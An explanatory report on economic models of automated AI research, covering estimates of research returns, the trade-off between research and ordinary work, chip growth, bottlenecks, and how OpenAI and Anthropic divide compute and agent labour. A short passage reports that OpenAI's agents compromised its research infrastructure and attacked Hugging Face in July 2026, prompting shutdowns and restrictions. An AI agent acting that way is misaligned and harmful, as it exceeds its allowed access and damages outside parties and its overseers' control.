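These figures assume that λ is 0.5 and that the owner never buys another chip. The owner with more researchers is three times as fast in every row, but it can't turn a process that is slowing down into one that is speeding up. (Ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times better, and it may reach some limit long before that.)

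A rising research share can make progress look self-sustaining for a while. Suppose r and λ are both 0.5, so β is 1. When the owner raises the share from 10% to 90%, progress triples in speed, and anyone measuring it during the move would see rapid acceleration. By the time the software is nine times better, progress is back to its original speed. The owner can't repeat this because it has few AI workers left to move. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute that runs AI for internal coding may be partly a boost of this kind.

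Because of the same exponent, the first workers assigned to research add a lot of speed. With λ at 0.5, an owner gets 32% of the maximum research speed by assigning 10% of its workers to research, and 50% by assigning a quarter of them. So if r is above 1, a quarter of the workers can start an acceleration, and assigning all of them would only start it sooner.

### How large is r?

Nobody can observe λ and β separately, but r can be estimated from history. When software and research effort both grow at steady rates, the equation implies that software grows r times as fast as research effort does. Tadepalli puts efficiency growth at about 2.5-fold a year and growth in research staff at about 2.4-fold, which gives

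r = ln 2.51 ÷ ln 2.36 ≈ 1.07.

Each doubling of all the research done so far then makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of two that keeps progress at a constant pace. The 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so progress could either fizzle out or accelerate explosively.

Tadepalli compares this result with earlier estimates, including those from a 2024 study of computer chess by Erdil, Besiroglu and Anson Ho, and a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Davidson that compares several areas of software. Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

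| Estimate | What it covers | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | none given | 1–4 |

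Most of the central values are a little above 1, which is weak evidence for acceleration. The ranges are wide, and several of the estimates share data and methods, so they are not independent.

Much of the disagreement is over the numerator, which is how fast AI software has been improving. One of Tadepalli's sources tracks the cost of running open models that reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Excluding the effect of better hardware, that cost fell about 3.2-fold a year. This source alone would put r at about 1.4.

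A second source, Gundlach and colleagues (2025), points the other way. They retrained old AI designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to the largest training runs. The innovations they could account for made training about 6,900 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but nearly all of that gain came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. Without those changes, efficiency improved by a factor of about 2.6 over the 11 years, which would give an r of only 0.1.

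If that is right, an owner that stopped buying chips might find that its AI researchers had little left to improve. Ordinary work would then matter even to an owner that cared only about better AI, because it pays for the bigger training runs that make new algorithms useful. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation. Compute was growing quickly in those years, so researchers had much more reason to look for methods that work at large scale than for ones that work on a fixed number of chips. If they tried, they might find plenty of methods that work without more chips.

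The denominator is also a problem because Tadepalli counts only staff as research effort, although experiment compute grew quickly over the same period. If some of the progress came from the extra chips, r on a fixed number of chips is lower than these figures. Cunningham and colleagues count both experiment compute and staff, and assume that each triples every year. They take software efficiency to be tripling too, so their r is exactly 1. It would be 2.1 if they used another estimate they cite, a tenfold improvement each year.

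r may not stay constant, either. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", which happen when AI workers can improve only part of the software. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute in a training run, and AI workers make one of them almost free. Training then costs half as much, however brilliant the work was, and progress stalls until somebody improves the other process. Some improvements have a natural ceiling as well. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, nobody can improve that figure more than twofold.

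### Thresholds before full automation

All of this assumes that AI workers can do a researcher's whole job. Tadepalli also models the period before that, when people still do some research tasks. For research to accelerate in that period, he finds, the cost of running AI has to fall fast enough, which r measures, and AI has to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough.

Tadepalli measures the second using METR's time horizons, the length of the tasks that AI completes half of the time. These have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do. This looks fast enough, since he gets 3.45 on a scale where 1 is again the threshold, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

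Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose, and the data behind them are poor. A more reliable result is that the condition on falling running costs was the tighter constraint in 80% of the draws. Human-level AI workers could by definition take over the last human tasks, which would leave only that constraint. The model never reaches that point, because people always do some of the work in it.

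Cunningham and colleagues express the same threshold in terms of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI benchmark results into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, so switching to it would have to speed up all of Anthropic's research by at least 15% to meet the threshold.

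The true figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the Claude model of February 2025. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9% per point. The economists think even the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, but they also think the gain per point is rising, so the loop could pass the threshold later.

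In this version of the model, the owner's choices can change the threshold. A better AI improves only the research that AI workers do, so how much it helps depends on the share of the research budget spent on running them. The economists lack data on this share, but their other estimates imply how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. On the estimates they use, an extra point on the index makes an AI worker roughly 15% to 30% more productive. At the higher figure, AI workers would need slightly more than half of the research budget, while at the lower one, even the whole budget wouldn't quite be enough. These estimates combine two studies of different tasks, so the result is rough, but it suggests that companies with thousands of human researchers could be well below a threshold that a fully automated company would pass.

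### Adding the chips that ordinary work pays for

The software equation assumes a fixed number of chips, but growing companies add chips. Modeling the hardware loop therefore requires a second assumption about how fast revenue from ordinary work can pay for more chips.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that

- software doubles in a year when s is 10%, and λ is 0.5;
- the number of chips would double in a year if every AI worker did ordinary work, and grows in proportion to the share that does.

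The number of AI workers is A × H, so its growth rate is the sum of the two. In doublings a year, that is

√(10s) + (1 − s).

| Research share | Software doublings a year | Chip doublings a year | Time for the AI workforce to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.32 | 0.99 | 9.2 months |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 6.3 months |
| 50% | 2.24 | 0.50 | 4.4 months |
| 90% | 3.00 | 0.10 | 3.9 months |

Raising the research share from 1% to 10% triples the owner's software progress and reduces its chip growth only slightly. Raising it from 50% to 90% eliminates most of the remaining chip growth but changes total growth much less. In this example, the workforce grows fastest at first if everyone does research, but each doubling takes only about two weeks less than with an even split.

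The best share depends on how fast ordinary work could buy chips. If it could double their number every six months instead of every year, the workforce would grow at √(10s) + 2(1 − s) doublings a year. The extra software from moving a few more workers into research then equals the chips lost when

√10 ÷ (2√s) = 2, so s = 10/16 = 62.5%.

The workforce would then double in 3.7 months. Any research share from 50% to 90% gives a doubling time within about two days of the best one, so the owner needn't choose the share precisely.

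A six-month doubling isn't far from recent experience. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. But investors and the older businesses of the big technology companies have paid for much of this growth, so the estimate shows how fast manufacturers can expand but is little guide to how fast the wages of AI workers could pay for chips. If outside money pays for the chips whatever the AI workers do, the owner gives up no chips by choosing research and can set s as high as its investors will tolerate.

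### Why the best share changes over time

The doubling times are only starting values. The table compares two owners over several years, one with 10% of its AI workers in research and the other with 90%. It gives each AI workforce as a multiple of its starting size, under the original assumption that chips would double yearly at s = 0.

| | 10% in research | 90% in research |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5, after 1 year | 3.7 | 4.5 |
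| r = 0.5, after 2 years | 13 | 11 |
| r = 0.5, after 5 years | about 610 | 63 |
| r = 1.2, after 1 year | 4.3 | 11 |
| r = 1.2, after 2 years | 28 | about 240 |

If r is 0.5, the research-heavy owner leads at first but falls behind after about 20 months, because its software gets harder to improve and it has bought few chips to compensate. When r is below 1 and chips grow steadily, the growth rate of software eventually settles at r ÷ (1 − r) times the growth rate of chips. This formula doesn't include the research share, which affects long-run growth only by slowing chip purchases. A smaller share is therefore better in the long run, as long as it isn't zero.

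If r is 1.2, the research-heavy owner's lead keeps growing. After five years, the equation would give the first owner more than 30 million times its original workforce, and the second vastly more. No real company could grow that much, so some limit that the equation ignores would have stopped the growth much earlier.

An owner can change the share during the five years. With r below 1, it does best by starting with a lot of research and moving workers into ordinary jobs as the software gets harder to improve. Davidson and Shulman expected this sequence, and here it follows from diminishing returns alone, without a race between companies or any delay in finding customers. With r well above 1, the owner has reason to keep workers in research until the software approaches its limits.

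These results may understate the chip loop, because the example assumes that better software doesn't increase what each chip earns. If a chip ran twice as many workers and each still earned the same wage, ordinary work would pay for chips twice as fast, so software progress would speed up the hardware loop too. The size of this effect depends on how quickly wages for AI workers fall as their number rises.

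### Limits on how fast a loop can turn

The equation also treats progress as continuous, so each improvement immediately helps with the next. Ord points out that real improvements come in steps, because somebody has to design, train and test a new system before it can do any research. He calls the length of one cycle the generation time.

A large research share shortens only part of the cycle. Suppose doubling the software takes 12 months, with 10 spent on research and 2 on training the new system. Tripling the speed of research cuts the 10 months to about 3.3, but training still takes 2. The cycle then lasts about 5.3 months, rather than the 4 months that dividing the whole cycle by three would give.

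Generation time also determines how extreme growth can get. In an early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AIs design computers, and each doubling of computer speed halves the time until the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third takes six months, so an infinite number of doublings would fit into four years. Ord proves that this kind of growth requires cycles that shrink towards zero. If cycles have any minimum length, even a day, the number of AI workers stays finite at every date.

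This rules out only the mathematical extreme. Even with a fixed cycle, growth can be faster than exponential, as when the workforce doubles in one cycle, quadruples in the next, and grows 16-fold in the one after that. Ord expects a period like this to end when the cycle can't get any shorter. He also notes that A measures how cheaply AI runs, not how intelligent it is. Because AI researchers could also work on intelligence, he thinks the model may give a lower bound on what is possible.

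### From more AI workers to more output

An AI workforce could double in six months without economic output doubling as quickly. Even at 30% annual growth, which forecasters often call explosive, output would take about 2.6 years to double.

One reason is that AI workers start as a small part of the workforce. On the brain-based estimate, there could have been 64 million of them at the end of 2025, so the first doubling would add about 2% to the labour of the world's 3 billion human workers.

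Suppose the doubling times in the first illustration applied to all 64 million and stayed constant. How long would it take before 3 billion AI workers were doing ordinary work?

| Research share | Time until 3 billion AI workers do ordinary work |
|---|---|
| 1% | 51 months |
| 10% | 36 months |
| 50% | 29 months |
| 90% | 34 months |

The owners who put 90% into research reach the goal only slightly sooner than those who put in 10%. Their workforce grows much faster, but they need 30 billion AI workers to have 3 billion in ordinary jobs. Raising the share from 1% to 10% makes more difference. It takes workers away from the economy at the start, but the workforce then grows fast enough to reach the goal more than a year sooner, so in this example a 10% share speeds up both AI progress and economic growth.

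Owners could do better still by keeping 90% of their AI workers in research until they had 3 billion in total, and then moving them all into ordinary jobs. This would take about 21 months. People outside the AI companies would see nearly two years of modest change, followed by a sudden, huge increase in labour. Customers would have to find work for 3 billion new employees at once, which would be difficult.

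Three billion AI workers would double the world's labour, but would raise output by only about half without new equipment. Raising output much further would require more factories, vehicles and power plants, which AI workers can design but which still have to be built. It would also require a way to get the tasks done that AI workers can't do.

### Weak links

Economists call such tasks weak links, because almost everything takes many steps to produce and a slow step holds up the rest. An AI worker can plan a house in an afternoon, but the buyer can't move in until someone has laid the foundations. Once planning is that fast, speeding it up further helps little, because construction accounts for nearly all of the time and cost.

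A formula from Tadepalli's paper shows how tight this limit can be. He uses it for the tasks in AI research, but the mathematics is almost the same as in models of the whole economy. If AI does a fraction α of all tasks in unlimited amounts, and people move to the tasks that remain, output can rise by at most a factor of

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At Tadepalli's value of 0.61, which comes from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how automation would affect the economy, output can rise about sixfold if AI does half of all tasks. That is between two and three doublings, no matter whether the AI workforce has doubled ten times or a hundred. If AI does 80% of tasks, the maximum is about 62-fold, or nearly six doublings. (With a slightly lower elasticity of 0.5, these limits fall to fourfold and 25-fold.)

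So output growth eventually depends on how fast α rises, which in turn depends on robots, regulation and people's willingness to deal with machines. A larger research share helps only if AI researchers can make AI capable of the remaining tasks. Making AI cheaper at tasks it already does won't help, because those tasks no longer limit output.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti based their forecast on this idea. They found that output would be 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060 than it would otherwise be. If output would otherwise grow by 2% a year, those gains equal about two and nine years of growth. Their model already automates the search for ideas, so putting more AI workers into research wouldn't by itself remove the limit.

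Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a much more extreme result from similar assumptions. They use a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. When they fully automate software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, simulated growth becomes infinite within six years. A small amount of automation elsewhere is enough because the feedback loops reinforce each other. Better software raises output and improves hardware research, and both lead to better AI.

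Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, so much of the difference between the two papers is about how fast that happens. Jones and Tonetti use the pace of past automation, which may still apply to laying building foundations but looks too slow for office jobs that an AI worker could take over without new machinery.

### Loops that run outside AI research

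Some of the strongest feedback may come from workers who don't count towards the research share. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough, judgement-based odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating progress by itself: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for making more chips. The two loops with the better odds are both part of hardware production.

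Trammell and Korinek reach a compatible conclusion in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the economics of full automation. If machines could do all production work, including making more machines, growth would rise dramatically even without automated research. Automating research would bring that rise sooner, but might not cause it alone.

Loops that are too weak individually can also accelerate progress together. Cunningham and colleagues show that this happens when the combined strength of the software loop and the economic loops exceeds 1. With their estimate of a 9% gain per index point, the software loop has a strength of about 0.6, so the economic loops would have to add more than about 0.4. Nobody has measured the economic loops, and the economists expect them to work more slowly. An owner who put no AI workers in research would cut the software loop, and one who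 put none in ordinary jobs would have to rely on investors for the economic loops.

### How published models set the share

Few models include a choice between AI research and ordinary work. In his 2023 takeoff model, Davidson assumed how fast spending on chips and research would rise, with faster growth once AI had become obviously valuable. He thought there was about a 50% chance that AI would go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in less than three years. That forecast is about what AI could do, and output might take longer to respond.

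GATE treats investment as a choice, so investment increases when expected returns from AI are higher. This is closer to an owner's decision, but GATE models investment across a whole economy, and one company may keep far less of the benefit from research than the economy does.

Tadepalli gives his AI researchers a fixed stock of chips, which customers never compete for, and divides the researchers' time optimally among research tasks. Cunningham and colleagues let revenue pay for more compute but leave the decision to automate research for later work. Their thresholds, like the value of r, describe what would happen once an owner had committed AI workers to research, not how many it would commit.

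## How AI companies divide compute and AI labour today

AI companies already divide their compute between research and serving customers, and AI agents already do part of the research. Public information about this division comes from leaked documents, outside estimates and company announcements. None of the main figures for OpenAI or Anthropic comes from audited accounts.

### OpenAI's spending since 2024

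The most detailed breakdown is of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. According to press reports on documents OpenAI gave investors that September, the company spent $3 billion on compute for training, $1.8 billion on running its models and $1 billion on research. The $1 billion for research was only part of the cost, which OpenAI spread over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full cost $2 billion. On that assumption, training and research took $5 billion, or 74% of the compute budget, and running models took the other 26%.

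The two-year assumption makes little difference. Training and research would have taken 69% of the budget if OpenAI hadn't spread the cost at all, and 77% if it had spread the cost over three years. A bigger weakness is that the documents relied on forecasts for the last quarter of 2024. Epoch AI thinks the totals are about right, partly because they fit OpenAI's revenue of around $3.7 billion and its large reported losses. The breakdown probably leaves out what Microsoft spent to run OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot, so the 26% understates how much compute customers used.

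Epoch AI reports that OpenAI was projected to spend about $9 billion on research and training in 2025. OpenAI has committed to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, so the 2025 budget would be about $17 billion. Research and training would then have taken 54% of it and serving customers 46%. This is close to Epoch AI's separate estimate that running models took about 44% of OpenAI's compute that year, though both figures may depend on the same company projections.

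| Year | Research and training | Serving customers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $5 billion (74%) | $1.8 billion (26%) | Leaked documents and an assumption about accounting |
| 2025 | About $9 billion (54%) | About $8 billion (46%) | Projected research spending and an approximate total |
| 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Company commitment of about $50 billion in total |

On these figures, compute for customers grew more than fourfold between 2024 and 2025, while compute for research and training grew 1.8-fold. If compute for research and training grew 1.8-fold again in 2026, it would cost about $16 billion, only a third of the total. If it kept its 2025 share, it would cost $27 billion.

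Customers could well use much of the increase. OpenAI says demand for its models is growing faster than capacity. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic has moved to secure more compute because demand for its models is growing rapidly.

### Most research compute doesn't run AI workers

A company could use 74% of its compute for research and training without any AI workers doing research. In 2024, OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute, mostly for experiments and other development work that people directed. Only about $500 million, or 10%, paid for the final training runs of models OpenAI released, according to Epoch AI. The rest paid for tests at different scales, artificial training data, basic research and similar work.

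Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese AI companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models. Epoch AI's researchers based some of their estimates on public filings, which should be more reliable than leaked projections.

The small share spent on final training runs also suggests that competitors could benefit a lot from OpenAI's research. Epoch AI points out that a competitor that learns which ideas worked can skip most of the exploration, so it could match OpenAI's 2024 models for a fraction of the $5 billion.

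To measure AI labour in research, we need to know how much compute runs AI agents that write code, start experiments or interpret results. Cunningham and colleagues lacked data on this share of research spending.

OpenAI has published how fast this use is growing, but not how large it is. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of research compute going to this use rose 100-fold over six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, because it can't exceed 100%. A starting share of 0.1% would have grown to 10%, and one of 0.01% to 1%.

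Over the same six months, the number of tokens agents used inside the company grew about 22-fold. This count includes teams such as sales and finance, so it doesn't measure research alone either.

### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting a workday as eight hours. That is about 25 agent-hours for each person's workday, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked.

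By this measure, agents worked about 76% of the hours in OpenAI's research organisation (3.1 ÷ 4.1). But an agent's hour may be worth much more or much less than a researcher's. OpenAI also counts everyone in the organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who maintain infrastructure.

The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers for direct access to its models, and the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Willison (2026) estimates from OpenAI's chart that the median was near zero in February and about $150 in June. He guesses that the steep rise after late July came when employees got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the increase may reflect a more expensive model rather than more work.

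These figures allow a rough estimate of how much AI labour OpenAI devotes to research. Average use must have been at least $940 a day per researcher, because the top tenth used at least $7,000 each and the next four-tenths at least $600. If we assume that the average is $2,000 and that the research organisation has 2,000 people who work 250 days a year, the agents' work would be worth $1 billion a year at customer prices.

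For comparison, customers' use can be estimated from OpenAI's revenue, which was $3.7 billion in 2024. If revenue has tripled each year, the typical rate for AI companies, it would be about $33 billion in 2026, and research would account for about 3% of AI use at OpenAI. If the headcount and average use were both twice as high, the share would be about 11%. The true share is probably lower, because the estimate leaves out people who use ChatGPT for free.

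Research's share is even smaller when measured in workers. If 2,000 people each used 3.1 agent-workdays a day, that would equal 6,200 agents working eight-hour days. Epoch AI's median estimate of OpenAI's digital workforce in autumn 2025 was 7 million, so fewer than one in a thousand would have been doing OpenAI's research. At the low end of the range, 400,000, the share would still have been under 2%. This compares agent-hours in 2026 with a token-based estimate for 2025, so it shows only that research agents are probably few compared with the AI labour that customers use.

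For comparison, AI 2027's forecast for the leading company in 2026 implies that research gets about 12% of the compute that runs AI workers. OpenAI's real share could be that high, but only if it has many more researchers or uses agents much more heavily than in the estimate above.

### What Anthropic's 26% measures

Anthropic published measurements of Claude's role in its AI research and development on 17 September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. Claude either leads or collaborates with people on more than 90% of it.

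The levels come from Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), which divides AI research into more than sixty tasks, such as monitoring a training run, and proposes a scale for AI's role in each. The scale runs from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which counts as leading, AI completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. Anthropic applied the scale to internal records, including Slack messages, and found no area of research in which Claude had reached level 5.

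Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective, and someone else might decide that Claude only collaborated on a task that Anthropic says Claude led. Tracking the same list of tasks over time may also cause problems. For instance, if future AI researchers don't need to write memos for each other, automating memos won't matter much.

The 26% is the share of research that Claude leads, not the share of AI workers that do research. Suppose an AI company runs a million AI workers, and 30,000 of them (3%) do research and lead 26% of it. A year later, it runs 10 million AI workers, and 200,000 of them (2%) do research and lead all of it. The share of research led by AI has almost quadrupled, but the share of AI workers doing research has fallen because the number serving customers grew faster.

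Anthropic also said that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. This is closer to a count of AI workers, but the figure leaves out agents on other platforms, and some of the engineering may be for products rather than AI research. Agents made more than a billion decisions that month. If the 30,000 made all of them, each averaged one about every 80 seconds, so they were probably not just waiting for instructions.

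This number is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's. If 30,000 agents run day and night, they do 90,000 eight-hour workdays of work each day. Even if that work were divided among the roughly 10,000 employees Epoch AI counted at all the frontier companies combined, it would come to nine agent-workdays per person, nearly three times OpenAI's ratio. Either Anthropic uses far more agents per employee, or the two companies count them differently.

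Anthropic also reported that about 6% of its compute for AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July. For research driven by AI, the share was about 12%. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* notes that Anthropic called these figures conservative, because it counted work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally. Neither percentage measures how much compute Anthropic used for customers.

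### What revenue shows about demand

Revenue is some of the best evidence that people want AI for ordinary work, because customers have to pay for it. Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI's estimate that AI companies' revenue has grown around threefold a year, though Anthropic is a notable exception. OpenAI's compute for customers grew even faster between 2024 and 2025, which is consistent with strong demand, though some of that compute served free users.

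Not all revenue from AI access pays for AI workers to do ordinary economic work. Some comes from personal use, such as a student planning a holiday with a chatbot subscription, and some comes from AI developers that rent a rival's agents for their own research.

In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. But they were thinking of tools that help employees, and a firm might have much more use for AI it could rent as a complete substitute for an employee.

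Revenue can also understate the value of ordinary work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much they would accept to give up AI chatbots, and estimated that users' benefit was substantially larger than the companies' revenue. But as with research spillovers, an owner has no reason to count benefits it can't charge for.

For now, revenue doesn't tightly limit research, because outside investment pays for most of the AI companies' spending, as Cunningham and colleagues note.

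### When safety decisions interrupt research

A company may also move compute because it thinks some research has become too dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with more restrictions.

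OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards successful attempts. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the compute Astra still used for it went to testing safety and security improvements.

On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might be capable of extremely dangerous cyberattacks, and restricted it to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%, but compute for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the reduction. These percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the total, which fell by only about 2%.

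OpenAI concludes that researchers will find other uses for compute when new controls prevent them from using it as planned. Its figures support this for the week after 7 August. But they cover only reinforcement learning and don't show where the compute went after the larger drop in July, so some of that compute may have gone to customers or stood idle.

The pause also shows that training compute is a poor measure of how much AI labour a company uses. The median researcher's use of agents was roughly flat in early July, at about $150 to $165 a day on Willison's reading, and rose to about $600 by late August. So researchers used more AI labour while OpenAI was restricting the training of its best model. A pause in training may give researchers more reason to use agents, for example to find security flaws or rewrite experiments for the new environments.

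A safety decision would lower the research share more if it covered research agents, or all of a company's training rather than one class of model. Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* reports that Amodei has called for coordinated slowdowns in frontier AI development. If companies agreed to limit all AI research, ordinary work would be the obvious use for the AI workers this freed. If they limited only the largest training runs, they could move the workers to smaller research projects and leave the research share unchanged.

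### From today's agents to human-level workers

Cunningham and colleagues argue that today's spending is evidence of how much research would gain from more of each input. If a company divides its research budget as well as possible, the share it spends on each input equals the percentage by which research effort would increase with 1% more of that input. For example, if it spends 5% of the budget on AI workers, 1% more of them should increase research effort by 0.05%. Even if the company has misjudged, its spending reflects what it believes another AI worker would add.

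But this belief concerns agents that need human help. At OpenAI, someone had to intervene at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. A researcher can direct only so many such agents, so the number of human researchers limits how many agents are useful.

Human-level AI workers could direct each other, which would remove this limit in both research and ordinary work. A bank, for example, could let AI workers check its other AI workers. But the change might be larger in research, because AI companies employ so few human researchers. A company whose 2,000 researchers can each direct 10 agents has a use for 20,000 agents. If it no longer needed people to direct them, it might have a use for a million, provided it had enough compute for their experiments.

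The research share could also change quickly, so a small share today doesn't guarantee a small share in a few years. If research use grew 22-fold every six months, as OpenAI's internal use of agents recently did, while customers' use tripled every year, the research share would rise from the rough estimate of 3% to about 28% after six months and 83% after a year. This is very unlikely, because much of the recent growth came from researchers starting to use agents for the first time, which can't be repeated. Customers' use may also grow faster than revenue if prices fall.

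The split of total compute between research and serving customers is likely to be more stable than the split of AI workers between research and other work. OpenAI's research needs many chips for experiments whether people or AIs design them, and its customers help pay for those chips, so it would be surprising if either use of compute disappeared when AI reached human level. But even if total compute were split about 50:50, almost any share of AI workers could be doing research.

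The AI companies' choices also don't show how the rest of the world's AI chips are used, and Epoch AI thinks those chips are probably the majority. Many of them run recommendations, advertising or smaller models, and wouldn't switch to running AI researchers just because OpenAI moved its own AI workers into research.

### Figures that would track the research share

To track the research share, an AI company would have to publish three quantities for the same period: the compute that runs AI workers on AI research (R), the compute that runs them on its other internal work (O), and the compute that runs them for customers (C). The research share of compute is then

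s = R ÷ (R + O + C).

Suppose a company reports using 2 units of compute for research, 1 for other internal work and 37 for customers. Its research share is 5%. If other AI developers use 4 of the 37 customer units for their own AI research, then AI research takes up 15% of the company's compute in total. The company would therefore also need to estimate what customers use AI for. This may be possible without exposing individual customers, because Anthropic already uses a system called Clio to study how people use its models while protecting their privacy.

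To convert shares of compute into shares of workers, we would also need the average compute per AI worker for each kind of work, since research models may be much larger than the ones that serve customers. A common definition of an agent-hour would help too, since it is unclear whether OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays and Anthropic's 30,000 agents measure the same thing.

Experiment compute should be counted separately from all of these. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how it changes over time, along with their spending on human researchers, data and the compute that runs AI for research. They would also like to know what share of technical advances AI produces. If R rose tenfold while experiment compute and the number of advances hardly changed, the extra AI researchers would probably be waiting for chips or duplicating each other's work.

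OpenAI says AI companies should have to report publicly on their progress towards AI that improves itself, and Anthropic has urged other developers to publish measurements like its own. A requirement based on what these two companies publish now would show how much research AI does, but companies could meet it without revealing R, O or C. Unless cloud companies also reported what their customers use chips for, the figures would miss much of the AI labour outside the frontier developers.
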